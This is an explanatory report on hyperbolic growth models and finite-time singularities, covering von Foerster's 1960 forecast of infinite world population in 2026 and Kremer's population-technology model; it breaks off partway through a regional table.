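# Hyperbolic growth models of technological progress and the objection that they rest on too few observations

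## What hyperbolic growth is and why it implies a singularity

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger. An economy might grow 1% a year at one size, 2% at twice that size and 4% at four times that size. Exponential growth keeps the same percentage rate at every size. A quantity that grows hyperbolically reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity.

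Researchers are interested in such curves because some long historical series resemble them. World population took more than 1,600 years to double from 300 million to 600 million, 123 years to double from 1 to 2 billion, and 47 years to double from 2 to 4 billion (Johansen and Sornette, 2001, *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*). Researchers fitted hyperbolic curves first to population and later to world economic output, and some now use the same equations to ask whether AI systems that help build their own successors could make progress accelerate in the same way. Critics answer that history and the AI record contain too few separate observations to establish the curve. They also point out that the way the data are divided up can produce a singularity even when the underlying process has none.

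### How growth rate depends on size

If Y is the quantity, dY/dt is the amount it gains per year, and its growth rate is that gain as a share of Y, or (dY/dt)/Y. An economy of 100 that gains 2 in a year has a growth rate of 2%. If the growth rate stays fixed at g, Y doubles every (ln 2)/g years, or roughly 0.69/g. This doubling time is about 69 years at 1% growth and 35 years at 2%.

*Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) sorts growth curves by how the growth rate changes as Y gets bigger.

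Under linear growth, Y gains the same amount every year. That amount is a shrinking share of Y, so the growth rate falls and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Under exponential growth, the yearly gain is proportional to Y, so the growth rate and doubling time are constant.

Logistic growth has a ceiling, K. Its equation is dY/dt = g·Y·(1 − Y/K), so the growth rate is close to g while Y is small, half of g when Y is half of K, and zero when Y equals K. The graph is an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first, passes an inflection point, and then levels off. Demographers have used the logistic model since the nineteenth century for populations that run short of food or space.

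In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises as the quantity Y grows. The rate is a·Y^b, where a is a constant and b, the growth exponent, is greater than zero. With b = 1, the growth rate is proportional to size. With b = 0.5, it rises with the square root of size, so Y has to quadruple before the growth rate doubles. With b = 0, the growth rate doesn't depend on size, so growth is exponential.

Logistic and hyperbolic growth have similar equations, although their graphs look different. When multiplied out, the logistic equation has a positive term in Y and a negative term in Y². The physicist Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, changes the minus sign to a plus. Growth is then almost exponential at first, because Y² is negligible while Y is small, and becomes hyperbolic once the squared term dominates. The squared term in the logistic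 equation represents crowding, where each additional person makes further growth harder, but with a plus sign it means that each additional person makes growth easier.

### Solving the equation

Multiplying the growth rate a·Y^b by Y gives the yearly gain:

dY/dt = a·Y^(1+b)

Several fields write this equation with different letters. The philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes the power as a single number, equal to 1 + b in this report's notation, and allows it to take any value. A power of 0 gives linear growth, 1/2 gives quadratic growth, 1 gives exponential growth, and anything above 1 gives hyperbolic growth.

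The quickest way to solve it is to stop looking at Y and look at Y^(−b), which is 1/Y when b = 1. As Y grows this quantity shrinks. By the chain rule its rate of change is −b·Y^(−b−1) times dY/dt, and substituting the equation for dY/dt cancels every power of Y, leaving just −a·b. So Y^(−b) falls by the same amount every year. If Y starts at Y0, then after t years

Y^(−b) = Y0^(−b) − a·b·t

This is a falling straight line, and a falling straight line hits zero. It does so at

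T = 1/(a·b·Y0^b)

years after the start. For Y^(−b) to be zero, Y must be infinite, so T is the date of the singularity. Solving for Y itself gives

Y = Y0·(1 − t/T)^(−1/b)

When b = 1, this is a constant divided by the time remaining. Its graph is a hyperbola, hence the name. After T, the formula gives negative or otherwise meaningless values. Grosjean and Huillet (2016), in *Deterministic versus stochastic aspects of superexponential population growth models*, derive the same explosion time for a population using different notation.

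The formula for T gets simpler after one substitution. The product a·Y0^b is the growth rate at the start, which we can call g0. So

T = 1/(b·g0)

The constant a depends on whether Y is in dollars or billions of dollars, but b and the initial growth rate g0 do not, and they alone determine the date of the singularity. At any point on the curve, the time left is 1/(bg), where g is the current growth rate, so doubling either b or g halves it.

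The result also follows without calculus. On a hyperbolic curve, each doubling takes 2^(−b) times as long as the previous one, which for b = 1 means half as long. Reaching infinity takes infinitely many doublings, but if each takes a fixed fraction of the time of the last, the times add up to a finite total, just as 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on add up to 2. Any b above zero makes that fraction less than one, and Johansen and Sornette also say that an arbitrarily small positive power is enough. Some superexponential curves (those whose growth rate rises without limit) never reach infinity at a finite date, because their doubling times shrink too slowly.

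### An example by hand

If Y starts at 1, its initial growth rate is 1% a year, and b = 1, then T = 1/(1 × 0.01) = 100 years, and the straight line is 1/Y = 1 − t/100.

Y reaches 2 when 1/Y is one half, at year 50, and the growth rate is then 2%. Y reaches 4 at year 75, with a growth rate of 4%, and 8 at year 87.5. These doublings take 50, 25 and 12.5 years, and the whole series sums to 100 years. Restarting the calculation at year 50 with the growth rate of 2% gives a remaining time of 1/(1 × 0.02), or 50 years, which again leads to year 100.

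With b = 0.5 and everything else unchanged, T moves to year 200. The first doubling takes about 59 years, and each later doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before it. At year 100, when the other hyperbola becomes infinite, this one has reached 4.

The table compares these two curves to three others that also start at 1 with a growth rate of 1%. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 10.

| Year | Linear | Logistic | Exponential | Hyperbolic, b = 0.5 | Hyperbolic, b = 1 |
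|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 50 | 1.50 | 1.62 | 1.65 | 1.78 | 2 |
| 75 | 1.75 | 2.04 | 2.12 | 2.56 | 4 |
| 87.5 | 1.88 | 2.27 | 2.40 | 3.16 | 8 |
| 99 | 1.99 | 2.50 | 2.69 | 3.92 | 100 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 2.52 | 2.72 | 4.00 | infinite |

Most of the growth in the last column comes at the very end. Y takes 99 years to grow from 1 to 100, and about eleven months more to reach 1,000. Plotted on linear axes, the column shows a long flat stretch followed by a sudden take-off. No separate event causes the take-off, though someone looking at the graph may search for one. The same equation holds throughout, and as *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) emphasises, the growth rate climbs smoothly with no unusual acceleration at any point. Plotting 1/Y makes this easier to see, because the flat stretch and the take-off become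 one straight line.

### What the infinity means

In the mathematics, "singularity" means only that the model's curve has a vertical asymptote at T. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists "infinite progress" among the meanings people have given the word, but remarks that few, if any, find it plausible. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, note that people now apply the word to any very rapid take-off in AI, even when the curve has no mathematical singularity.

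One response is to reject the model because it predicts infinity. The economist Robert Solow joked that it is one thing for a quantity to pass every bound eventually and another for it to "exceed any stated bound before Christmas". Sandberg quotes growth theorists who formalized this objection by requiring that knowledge neither become infinite in finite time nor start from nothing at a finite date in the past. Growth with b above 0 fails the first condition, and growth with b below 0 fails the second. For example, with b = −0.5 and the starting values above, Y is zero 200 years before the start. Only b = 0 meets both conditions, so they concluded that growth must be exponential.

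I find it hard to see why a model should have to pass that test, and Sandberg's objection to it seems right.

The test assumes that one equation holds over infinite time, but a highly abstracted model of a complex process doesn't have to. Exponential growth would fail a comparable test, because no population can keep doubling forever in a finite space, yet biologists still use it to model the early growth of a bacterial colony.

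Proponents therefore conclude that something the equation leaves out must become important before T. Johansen and Sornette call singularities "mathematical idealisations" that foreshadow a change of regime. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, an analysis for the funder Open Philanthropy, compares them to the failure of classical physics near the speed of light, outside the range where its equations were accurate. He suggests that the neglected factors could include the depletion of natural resources and the time inventions take to spread. The calculus ignores such delays because it treats growth as infinitely many infinitely small steps, each taking effect at once. With real delays, the model produces very large numbers but no infinity. *Finite-Time Singularity Signature of Hyperinflation* makes the same point about any growth that proceeds in separate steps.

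A hyperbolic model can be useful long before its singularity, even if it eventually fails. Suppose the hyperbola with b = 1 fails at year 90, ten years before its singularity. By then it has correctly described a tenfold rise, where the exponential curve gives a factor of 2.5. Ord argues more generally that a hyperbola which fits for only a short time may fit over a very large range of sizes, and that it succeeds if it predicts that range better than equally simple rivals and explains the acceleration. Yakovenko finds that world population followed a hyperbola from about 1700 to 2000, growing roughly tenfold, and then fell away from the curve some thirty years before the singularity. The forecast of infinite population in 2026, which a group of scientists published in 1960, will therefore not come true.

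This defence leaves open when the model will fail. The equation makes T the latest possible date but gives no earliest one, so the model could fail next year. Genewein and colleagues call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, because in finite natural systems frictions usually lower growth rates well before the singularity and produce an S-shaped (logistic) curve. Such a curve can match a hyperbola over the past and still diverge from it completely later.

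### From data to an exponent

Applying the equation to the real world requires an estimate of b, which is hard to get from early data. The first row of the table shows that after ten years all five curves are at 1.10 or 1.11. An observer whose measurements were off by 2% could not tell them apart, though one of them levels off at 10 and another becomes infinite within the century. The problem is worse when b is small. With b = 0.01 and a starting growth rate of 1%, the singularity is 10,000 years away, and after a hundred years Y is 2.73, compared with 2.72 for the exponential. No plausible set of measurements could distinguish this curve from the exponential, which has no singularity.

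Longer records help if they contain enough good observations. When Johansen and Sornette tried to fit the curve directly to historical series, the points were so few and the fluctuations so large that many different solutions fitted almost equally well. They therefore assumed a singularity date, instead of estimating it from the data, and checked whether the data fell on a straight line when plotted against the time remaining until that date.

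Even a precise estimate of b applies only to the range of sizes in the data. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, measurements over a finite range can neither confirm that an explosion is under way nor rule one out. Growth that accelerates within the observed range can still slow at larger sizes. A forecast of explosive growth therefore needs separate justifications for inferring from the data that b is above 0 and for assuming that it stays above 0 at sizes nobody has observed.

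## The 1960 forecast of infinite population in November 2026

One hyperbolic forecast is old enough to compare with what happened. In *Doomsday*, published in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a formula to two thousand years of world population estimates and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. For some thirty years after publication, the world had more people than the formula predicted. Population then fell below the prediction, and United Nations projections put it at about 8.33 billion on the forecast date.

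### Why a larger population might grow faster

Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot started from births and deaths. If birth and death rates are fixed, a population grows exponentially. The usual adjustment for crowding gives the logistic curve, which fits populations of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes reasonably well.

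The authors thought humans might be different because they communicate. Animals that can't communicate well compete for limited food, so each newcomer makes life harder for the rest. People can form coalitions, and in the extreme case the whole population acts, in game-theory terms, like a single player whose only opponent is nature. A larger coalition may be better at fending off hazards and improving living conditions, so the growth rate could rise with population. The authors cited the growth of cities and of mass communication as signs of this, but called the idea tentative.

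To turn it into an equation they made the growth rate a power of the population N:

growth rate = a0·N^(1/k)

This is the hyperbolic equation with growth exponent b = 1/k. Its solution is

N = K/(t0 − t)^k

where t is the year, K is a constant and t0 is the date of infinite population, which they named "doomsday". The argument about coalitions gives a reason to expect a rising growth rate, but no reason to expect a power of N in particular. Support for that had to come from the data.

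### The fit and the date

A search of reference works produced 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. The authors discarded figures that looked like copies of one another, and left the 1958 figure out of the calculation. They then used least squares, which chooses the constants that make the squared gaps between curve and data as small as possible. It gave:

- t0 = 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years
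- K = 1.79 × 10^11, give or take 0.14 × 10^11
- k = 0.990, give or take 0.009

The growth exponent is therefore 1/0.990, or about 1.01, so the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to population. In the middle of 1960, with 66.4 years to go, the formula gives 2.8 billion people and a growth rate of 0.99/66.4, or 1.5% a year. Each doubling should take half of the time remaining. (The paper prints 44.5%, but its own formula gives 50%.)

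The typical gap between the curve and the estimates was about 7%, which is small for a quantity that grew almost thirtyfold along the curve. But the gap depends on which estimates one accepts, and ancient populations are very uncertain. The formula gives about 95 million people at the birth of Christ, well below most modern figures.

The decimal .87 falls in mid-November and, because it is rounded, could mean any day from the 12th to the 16th. Von Foerster's birthday was 13 November, and Yakovenko calls the choice of day a joke. The forecast's error of 5.5 years in either direction was too large to support a specific day.

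He didn't expect an infinite population either. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), he used the equation to draw attention to the trouble facing any population with accelerating growth. The paper ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or the average family to a little over two children. One suggestion was to tax larger families heavily.

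But "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" took the curve itself seriously. It claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years if he had used the formula with the population figures available to him. Elizabeth I would have come within 110 years and Napoleon within 30, and the paper put its own error at about 10 years. Much of this improvement comes from the date getting closer. The error is about a quarter of the time remaining for Charlemagne and Elizabeth, and about a seventh for Napoleon and the paper.

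They also ran the formula backwards, for fun. It gives a population of 200,000 a million years ago and of one about 200 billion years ago, although astronomers then put the age of the universe at 24 billion years. The authors replied that the assumption of communication loses its meaning that far back. That seems fair, but it means the equation holds only under certain conditions, and its forecast for the future depends on its own conditions too.

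### Objections, replies and early checks

*Science* printed two batches of letters about the article in 1961, and the cartoonist Walt Kelly drew three cartoons about it. Umpleby lists the exchange, which ran into 1962, in *Papers on World Population*. Demographers were used to projecting fertility and mortality separately, and the formula projected neither. According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), one complaint was that the forecast did not allow for practical limits on how quickly people can multiply.

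A rough calculation shows how strong that complaint is. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of the world's population. If each of them had a baby every year and nobody died, population would grow by about 25% a year. The formula passes that rate in late 2022, so it had to fail by then whatever happened to food or technology. This rules out the last four years of the curve but is little help in judging the sixty before them.

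Von Foerster and colleagues titled their 1962 reply *"Projections" versus "Forecasts" in Human Population Studies*. Demographers use "projection" for a calculation of what follows if certain trends continue, and "forecast" for a claim about what will happen. The 1960 article's subtitle stated a projection, because it made infinite population conditional on growth continuing as it had for two millennia. No later slowdown could refute that. But von Foerster and colleagues also made a forecast in the text. They concluded "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep pace with population for at least three more generations, so that our descendants would be squeezed to death before they starved. The part about technology has held up rather well.

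In later notes in *Science*, James Serrin (1975) and Stuart Umpleby (*World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, 1987) compared the formula with newer population figures. Both found population on the curve or above it. In *Binary Population Growth Processes* (1983), the physicist Fowler also reported that the yearly increase depends on the square of population, which is hyperbolic growth with b = 1. According to IBTimes UK, the formula was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections.

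The table compares the formula with the years in which population passed each round number. The dates up to 2011 come from Quaker Earthcare Witness (2021), and the last date comes from DataReportal's *Digital 2026* (2025). The formula's figures are for the middle of each year, except in the last row.

| Date | Actual population (billions) | Formula (billions) | Actual compared with formula |
|---|---|---|---|
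| 1930 | 2 | 1.9 | 3% above |
| 1960 | 3 | 2.8 | 7% above |
| 1974 | 4 | 3.6 | 12% above |
| 1987 | 5 | 4.7 | 6% above |
| 2011 | 7 | 12.0 | 42% below |
| November 2022 | 8 | 45 | 82% below |

Umpleby was right in 1987 that population was ahead of the 1960 forecast, but its lead had halved since 1974. Between those years population grew by about 1.7% a year, while the formula predicted 2.2%.

### How population left the curve

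World population growth peaked at about 2.1% a year in the late 1960s. The growth rate in the formula passes 2.1% around 1980 and keeps rising, so from then at the latest the actual population was growing more slowly than the formula predicted. But the population had been larger than predicted, and the forecast didn't catch up with it until about 1993, according to IBTimes UK. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* has the population still ahead in 1994, but the difference is too small to matter. Anyone who checked only the size of the population would have seen no sign that the forecast was failing until about 25 years after the growth rate peaked.

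By the start of the 2000s, population growth had fallen to roughly 1.2% a year, while the formula required 3.7%. StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), using the UN's 2024 projections, gives 8.301 billion people on 1 July 2026 and growth of 0.83% for the year. At that rate, the population reaches the 8.33 billion mentioned above on 13 November.

Even assuming a constant growth rate would have produced too high a forecast. In 1977 the demographer Keyfitz calculated in *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050* that world population would reach about 15 billion by 2050 if it kept growing at its then-current rate. The UN now expects it to pass 10 billion only in 2058.

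Mokslas plius' *End of the world in 2026?* blames the failure on the missing limit to resources. I don't think that fits what happened. A resource limit of the kind Malthus described would slow growth through hunger and early death, but life expectancy has risen and births have fallen. As Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains, population had grown because medicine, hygiene and food production kept more children alive, and not because people were having more babies. Once more children survived, families had fewer of them, helped by contraception and the move to cities. (The economist Michael Kremer's model of population and technology includes a similar change, in which richer families eventually choose fewer children.)

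Women had four children on average in the mid-1970s and have about 2.2 now, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag*. The birth rate is slightly less than half what it was in 1960. Both numbers are close to the targets that von Foerster and colleagues set for their peoplo-stat. Population is still growing because the large generations born earlier are now having children and because people live longer.

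### Was the curve ever two thousand years long?

The 1960 paper treated population growth since the time of Christ as one hyperbola. Yakovenko re-analysed population growth from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found several different regimes.

From 10,000 to 3000 BCE, population grew roughly exponentially and extremely slowly, doubling about every 1,900 years. Had that pace continued, there would be about 0.2 billion people today. After 3000 BCE the growth rate began to rise with population. Yakovenko fits this period with the plus-sign version of the logistic equation, which has a singularity in the year 3130. Around 1700 population switched to a much faster curve, with a downward slope about four times as steep on a graph of 1/N. The new line reaches zero in 2030, close to the 1960 forecast of 2026.

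A forecaster in 1690 with these data would therefore have put the singularity about 1,100 years later than a forecaster in 1960 did. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that Elizabeth I could have predicted the date to within 110 years. It also means the long record contains a large change of pace, with no sign of it in the earlier part of the curve. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, and shows that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose linearly with population from 1700 to 2000. The timing is suggestive, but many things rose steeply over those three centuries, so the linear relationship can't establish the cause.

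The stated error of 5.5 years also looks too small. Yakovenko reports that when Johansen and Sornette tried singularity dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 on data up to 2000, they got k values of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, all close to the value of 1 for a simple hyperbola. Mokslas plius finds that even a date of 2100, with k = 1.17, looks reasonable by eye.

After 2000 the points on the graph of 1/N bend away from the line before it reaches zero. Yakovenko describes the bend by replacing the time remaining, 2030 − t, with the square root of (2030 − t)² + 32². This quantity never falls below 32 years, so population peaks instead of becoming infinite. In this formula, population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.82 billion by 2062.

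Recent data already count against that forecast. The UN series passed 8.23 billion in 2025. Yakovenko fitted World Bank figures, which are slightly lower, but they also pass his predicted maximum by mid-2026 if the UN's yearly increase of about 69 million is added to the World Bank's 8.06 billion for 2023. His equation also implies growth of less than 0.4% in 2026, under half the UN's 0.83%. The UN expects a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, and its *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%. Yakovenko has much better evidence that hyperbolic growth has ended than he has for what will follow it.

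### What the good fit could not test

The forecast had more apparent support than most extrapolations get. It closely matched the 24 population estimates it was fitted to, then stayed at or below the actual population for three decades after publication. But this agreement did not test whether people would keep having large families once most of their children survived. Until the 1960s, better technology reduced deaths and sped up population growth, and the totals looked the same whether or not births would later fall. Separate data on births and deaths in each country would have been more informative than another century of population totals.

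The forecast failed because better technology did not lead to faster population growth. Hyperbolic growth requires that effect, and it also requires larger populations to produce better technology. The failure doesn't show that the second assumption was wrong, and food production did keep up with a population that more than doubled.

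## Kremer's model of population and technology

Von Foerster and colleagues chose their hyperbolic formula because it fitted the data. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer derived the formula from two standard economic assumptions and tested it on population estimates going back a million years. He also explained why population should eventually stop following the curve, so his full model doesn't predict an infinite population.

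### Two assumptions

Kremer assumes that ideas are nonrival, meaning that everyone can use the same idea at once. If one family eats a loaf of bread, another family can't, but any number of families can use the recipe. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* gives the example of a factory, where doubling output takes twice the physical inputs but doesn't require anyone to invent the production method again. An invention therefore costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion.

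Kremer also assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, regardless of population size. Twice as many people therefore produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them.

The assumption about population comes from Thomas Malthus. Population grows when income per person is above subsistence and shrinks when it is below. Because the amount of land is fixed, a larger population lowers income per person and a smaller one raises it, so income returns to subsistence. "Subsistence" here means the income at which population holds steady, which may be higher than the bare minimum for survival.

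### Deriving the growth rate

Kremer writes total output as

Y = A·p^α

where A is the level of technology, p is population and α is a number between 0 and 1. Land doesn't appear because its quantity is fixed and he sets it to 1. Since α is below 1, doubling the number of farmers on the same land less than doubles the harvest.

The quantity 1 − α is land's share of output. Kremer considers one-third a generous estimate, because landlords in sharecropping systems usually took less than half the crop, and people do some work besides farming even in very poor economies.

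Dividing output by population gives income per person:

y = A/p^(1−α)

By the Malthusian assumption, y stays at the subsistence level, which we can call m. Rearranging gives the population that the available technology can support:

p = (A/m)^(1/(1−α))

If land's share of output is one-third, population is proportional to the cube of technology. An invention that raises output by 10% lifts income per person to 10% above subsistence. Population then grows until it is 1.1 cubed, or 1.33, times its old size, and income per person is back at subsistence. There are now 33% more people who might invent something.

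When one quantity is a fixed power of another, its growth rate is that power times the other's growth rate. So

growth rate of p = (growth rate of A)/(1 − α)

Kremer then needs an equation for technology. He assumes that existing technology helps people invent in the same way that it helps them produce goods, so new ideas per year are g·p·A, where g measures how inventive each person is. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of g·p. Substituting this into the population equation gives

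growth rate of p = g·p/(1 − α)

This is hyperbolic growth with b = 1. If technology had instead advanced at a constant rate regardless of population, population would have grown exponentially.

The p in this equation is the number of people who share ideas, which need not be the population of a country. Kremer notes that Belgium was richer than Zaire although it had fewer people, because Belgians could use technology from everywhere and had the skills and institutions to do so. He therefore applies the equation to the whole world, or to regions that had no contact with one another.

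Kremer also considers whether poverty makes people less inventive, as the record of some poor and populous countries suggests. If it does, a sudden increase in population could reduce the total number of inventions by making everyone poorer. With land's share at one-third, this happens only if a person's chance of inventing something rises faster than the cube of income. The long-run result is the same either way, because in the Malthusian model population grows in response to better technology and income stays at subsistence.

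### How past ideas affect new ones

The equation for technology is the least secure part of the derivation. Kremer generalises it, following a proposal by the economist Charles Jones, to

growth rate of A = g·p^ψ·A^(φ−1)

The exponent ψ describes how research output depends on the number of people. It is 1 if twice as many people have twice as many ideas, lower if they duplicate each other's work, and higher if contact and specialisation make each of them more productive.

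The exponent φ describes how existing technology affects the search for new ideas. The simple model is the case φ = 1. With φ = 0, each person adds the same absolute amount to technology however advanced it already is, so that amount is a shrinking percentage of the total as technology grows. With φ below 0, each discovery makes the next one harder.

Because A is proportional to p^(1−α) in the Malthusian model, we can replace it and find the growth exponent for population:

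b = ψ + (φ − 1)(1 − α)

The table shows b for several values of φ, with ψ = 1 and land's share at one-third. The middle column gives the number of people needed to keep technology growing at the same percentage rate after it doubles.

| φ | People needed after technology doubles | Growth exponent b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the same number | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 times as many | 0.8 |
| 0 | 2 times as many | 0.67 |
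| −2 | 8 times as many | 0 |
| −2.1 | 8.6 times as many | −0.03 |
| −3 | 16 times as many | −0.33 |

Doubling technology allows the land to support 8 (2 cubed) times as many people. If fewer than 8 times as many people are enough to keep technology growing at the same rate, growth speeds up and the curve is hyperbolic. At φ = −2 the larger population is just enough, and growth is exponential. At φ = −2.1 it is slightly too small. The model therefore still has a singularity if ideas get moderately harder to find, but not if they get much harder to find.

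Kremer estimated φ = 0.4 and ψ = 1.2 from two conditions. The first was that b equal 1, as the historical data roughly suggested. The second was that ψ/(1 − φ) equal 2. In Jones's equation, the steady growth rate of technology is ψ/(1 − φ) times population growth, and in the modern economies that do most of the research, technology seemed to grow about 2% a year while population grew 1%.

He also used modern data to exclude values of φ above 1. With φ = 4, technology would accelerate even with a constant population, and the Malthusian assumption would again give b = 1. But technology has doubled since the Second World War, so its growth rate would have risen eightfold, and nothing close to that happened.

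More recent work points to a much lower φ. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that research effort was rising steeply across many industries while its productivity fell. For example, doubling the density of computer chips every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. According to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the whole American economy corresponds to φ = −2.1. The Asterisk article disputes the conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find.

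Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, reports that Kremer's model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth when this parameter is estimated from recent data, depending on the estimation method. The table shows how this can happen.

Roodman replies to this kind of worry in his paper. In his version of the model, some output is also invested in machines, buildings and education, so these grow along with population and technology. He finds that for any φ above −9, such an economy can't settle at a constant size and tends either to explode or to decay. When he recalculates Bloom and colleagues' estimate for his model, he gets φ = −3, which is still far above −9.

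Kremer's threshold of −2 differs from Roodman's of −9 because land has a different share in each case. With ψ = 1, b reaches zero when φ is 1 minus the reciprocal of land's share. That is −2 if the share is one-third and −9 if it is one-tenth, the share of natural resources in Roodman's example.

A land share of one-tenth may be reasonable for a modern economy, but it is hard to accept for the farming societies that Malthus's theory describes. In Kremer's data, population rose 225-fold between 10,000 BC and 1800. If land's share was one-third, technology had to become about six times as productive to support that growth. If it was one-tenth, technology had to improve by only about 70%, over a period that includes the whole development of agriculture. But the estimate φ = −2.1 comes from US data for 1930 to 2015, so there is little reason to apply it to ancient farmers either. Population totals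 cannot identify φ and ψ separately, because they give only an estimate of b, and many combinations of φ and ψ produce the same b.

### A similar model without a singularity

Kremer started from a model that the demographer Ronald Lee published in 1988. Like Kremer, Lee combined Malthus with the idea that population drives technology, but he followed the economist Ester Boserup, who argued that people adopt new methods when crowding forces them to. Kremer objected that people should then have made less effort to innovate as they became richer, but income and the pace of innovation rose together.

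The mathematical difference matters more for the singularity. As Roodman explains, growth rates in Lee's equations depend on the logarithms of population and technology, so each doubling of either adds a fixed amount to the growth rate. In Kremer's simple model, each doubling of population doubles the growth rate.

If growth starts at 1% and each doubling of population adds one percentage point, the growth rate is 2%, 3% and 4% after successive doublings, compared with 2%, 4% and 8% in Kremer's model. The second, third and fourth doublings take roughly 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 as long as the first, and the total time grows without limit as doublings continue. Growth therefore keeps accelerating, but population does not become infinite at any finite date.

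In Kremer's model, the growth rate of technology rises with population itself, which produces a singularity. If it rose with the logarithm of population instead, the model would include the same feedback between people and technology but would not produce a singularity. Neither nonrivalry nor the Malthusian assumption determines which form is correct.

### The test on world population

If Kremer's simple model is right, a graph of the population growth rate against population should be a straight line through the origin. If technology advanced independently of population, the line should instead be flat and above zero.

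Kremer divided the period from one million BC to 1990 into 37 intervals. He began with *Homo erectus* because he reasoned that the model should apply to a species with tools. For each interval, he compared the population at the start with the average growth rate over the interval. The best-fitting line has a slope of 0.524, with a standard error of 0.026, so each additional billion people is associated with about half a percentage point more growth per year. Its intercept is almost exactly zero, as the model predicts. The line accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates.

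For 1800, when there were 900 million people, the line gives growth of 0.47% a year, compared with an estimate of 0.58% in the data. For 1960, it gives 1.58%, compared with 2.02%. A hyperbola with b = 1 has 1/growth rate years left before its singularity, so the line puts the singularity about 63 years after 1960, in 2023. That is within a few years of the date von Foerster and colleagues found with a different method.

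Kremer repeated the regression with other periods, data and weights.

| Data | Intervals | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, from one million BC | 37 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| World, longer intervals count for more | 37 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| World, from 200 BC | 27 | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| World, nearly equal intervals from 200 BC | 11 | 1.11 | 0.85 |
| Deevey's world estimates | 10 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Clark's world estimates | 18 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
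| Durand's world estimates | 5 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Europe, from 200 BC | 22 | 1.55 | 0.55 |
| China, from 200 BC | 22 | 1.21 | 0.30 |
| India, from 200 BC | 22 | 4.08 | 0.78 |

The slope is positive in every regression. It is steeper with nearly equal intervals because most of those intervals are 200 years long, and in the model population growth speeds up during such a long interval. The slopes for Europe, China and India should also be steeper, since each regression uses the population of only one region, while ideas could arrive from elsewhere. Because ideas could move between regions, these three regressions aren't separate tests of the model.

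Wars and epidemics account for some of the scatter. The Mongol conquests reduced China's population from 115 million to 86 million between 1200 and 1300, and the Black Death killed about a third of Europeans. In the unweighted regression, the relationship between population and growth is no longer statistically significant by the usual test if the data stop soon after these disasters.

Kremer also estimated b instead of assuming that it was 1. Four versions gave 0.91, 1.03, 1.22 and 1.43, but he advised caution because a wide range of values fitted almost equally well. If b was about 1, the low modern estimate of φ, −2.1, is puzzling. With land's share at one-third, it implies that ψ was about 2, so doubling the population would have quadrupled its research. Either φ was much higher in the past, or something other than population was speeding up technology.

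Roodman criticises how Kremer's regression treats chance events. In a hyperbolic model, a plague that reduces population also slows growth in later periods, so its effects build up over time. Kremer's method ignores this accumulation and adds a separate random error to each interval. Roodman thinks the method probably understates how often extreme outcomes occur, but he credits Kremer as the first to fit such a model to data with proper econometrics.

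The data are a more basic source of doubt because the early figures are very uncertain and Birchenall (2007), in *Population and Technology*, finds that the hyperbolic pattern depends heavily on the modern figures.

### Regions cut off by rising seas

Kremer's other test doesn't need a long series of population estimates. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world. The Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, then had almost no contact with one another until after 1492.

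If these regions started with similar technology and similar numbers of people per square kilometre, the larger ones had more people. According to the model, they should have invented more and ended up with better technology and denser populations.

By 1500 the regions ranked in technology as the model predicts. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and the elaborate calendars of the Aztecs and Maya. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians, according to the account Kremer uses, lacked even the boomerang, the spear-thrower, bone tools and a way of making fire. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut the island off.

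The four inhabited regions can be ranked in 24 ways, so the predicted order has a 1 in 24 probability of occurring by chance. Including Flinders Island as a fifth region lowers that probability to 1 in 120.

Kremer then used the model to calculate how dense each region's population should have been. He gave every region the same starting density, about 0.03 people per square kilometre, and chose the model's constant so that the calculated density for the Old World matched the historical figure.

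| Region | Land (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
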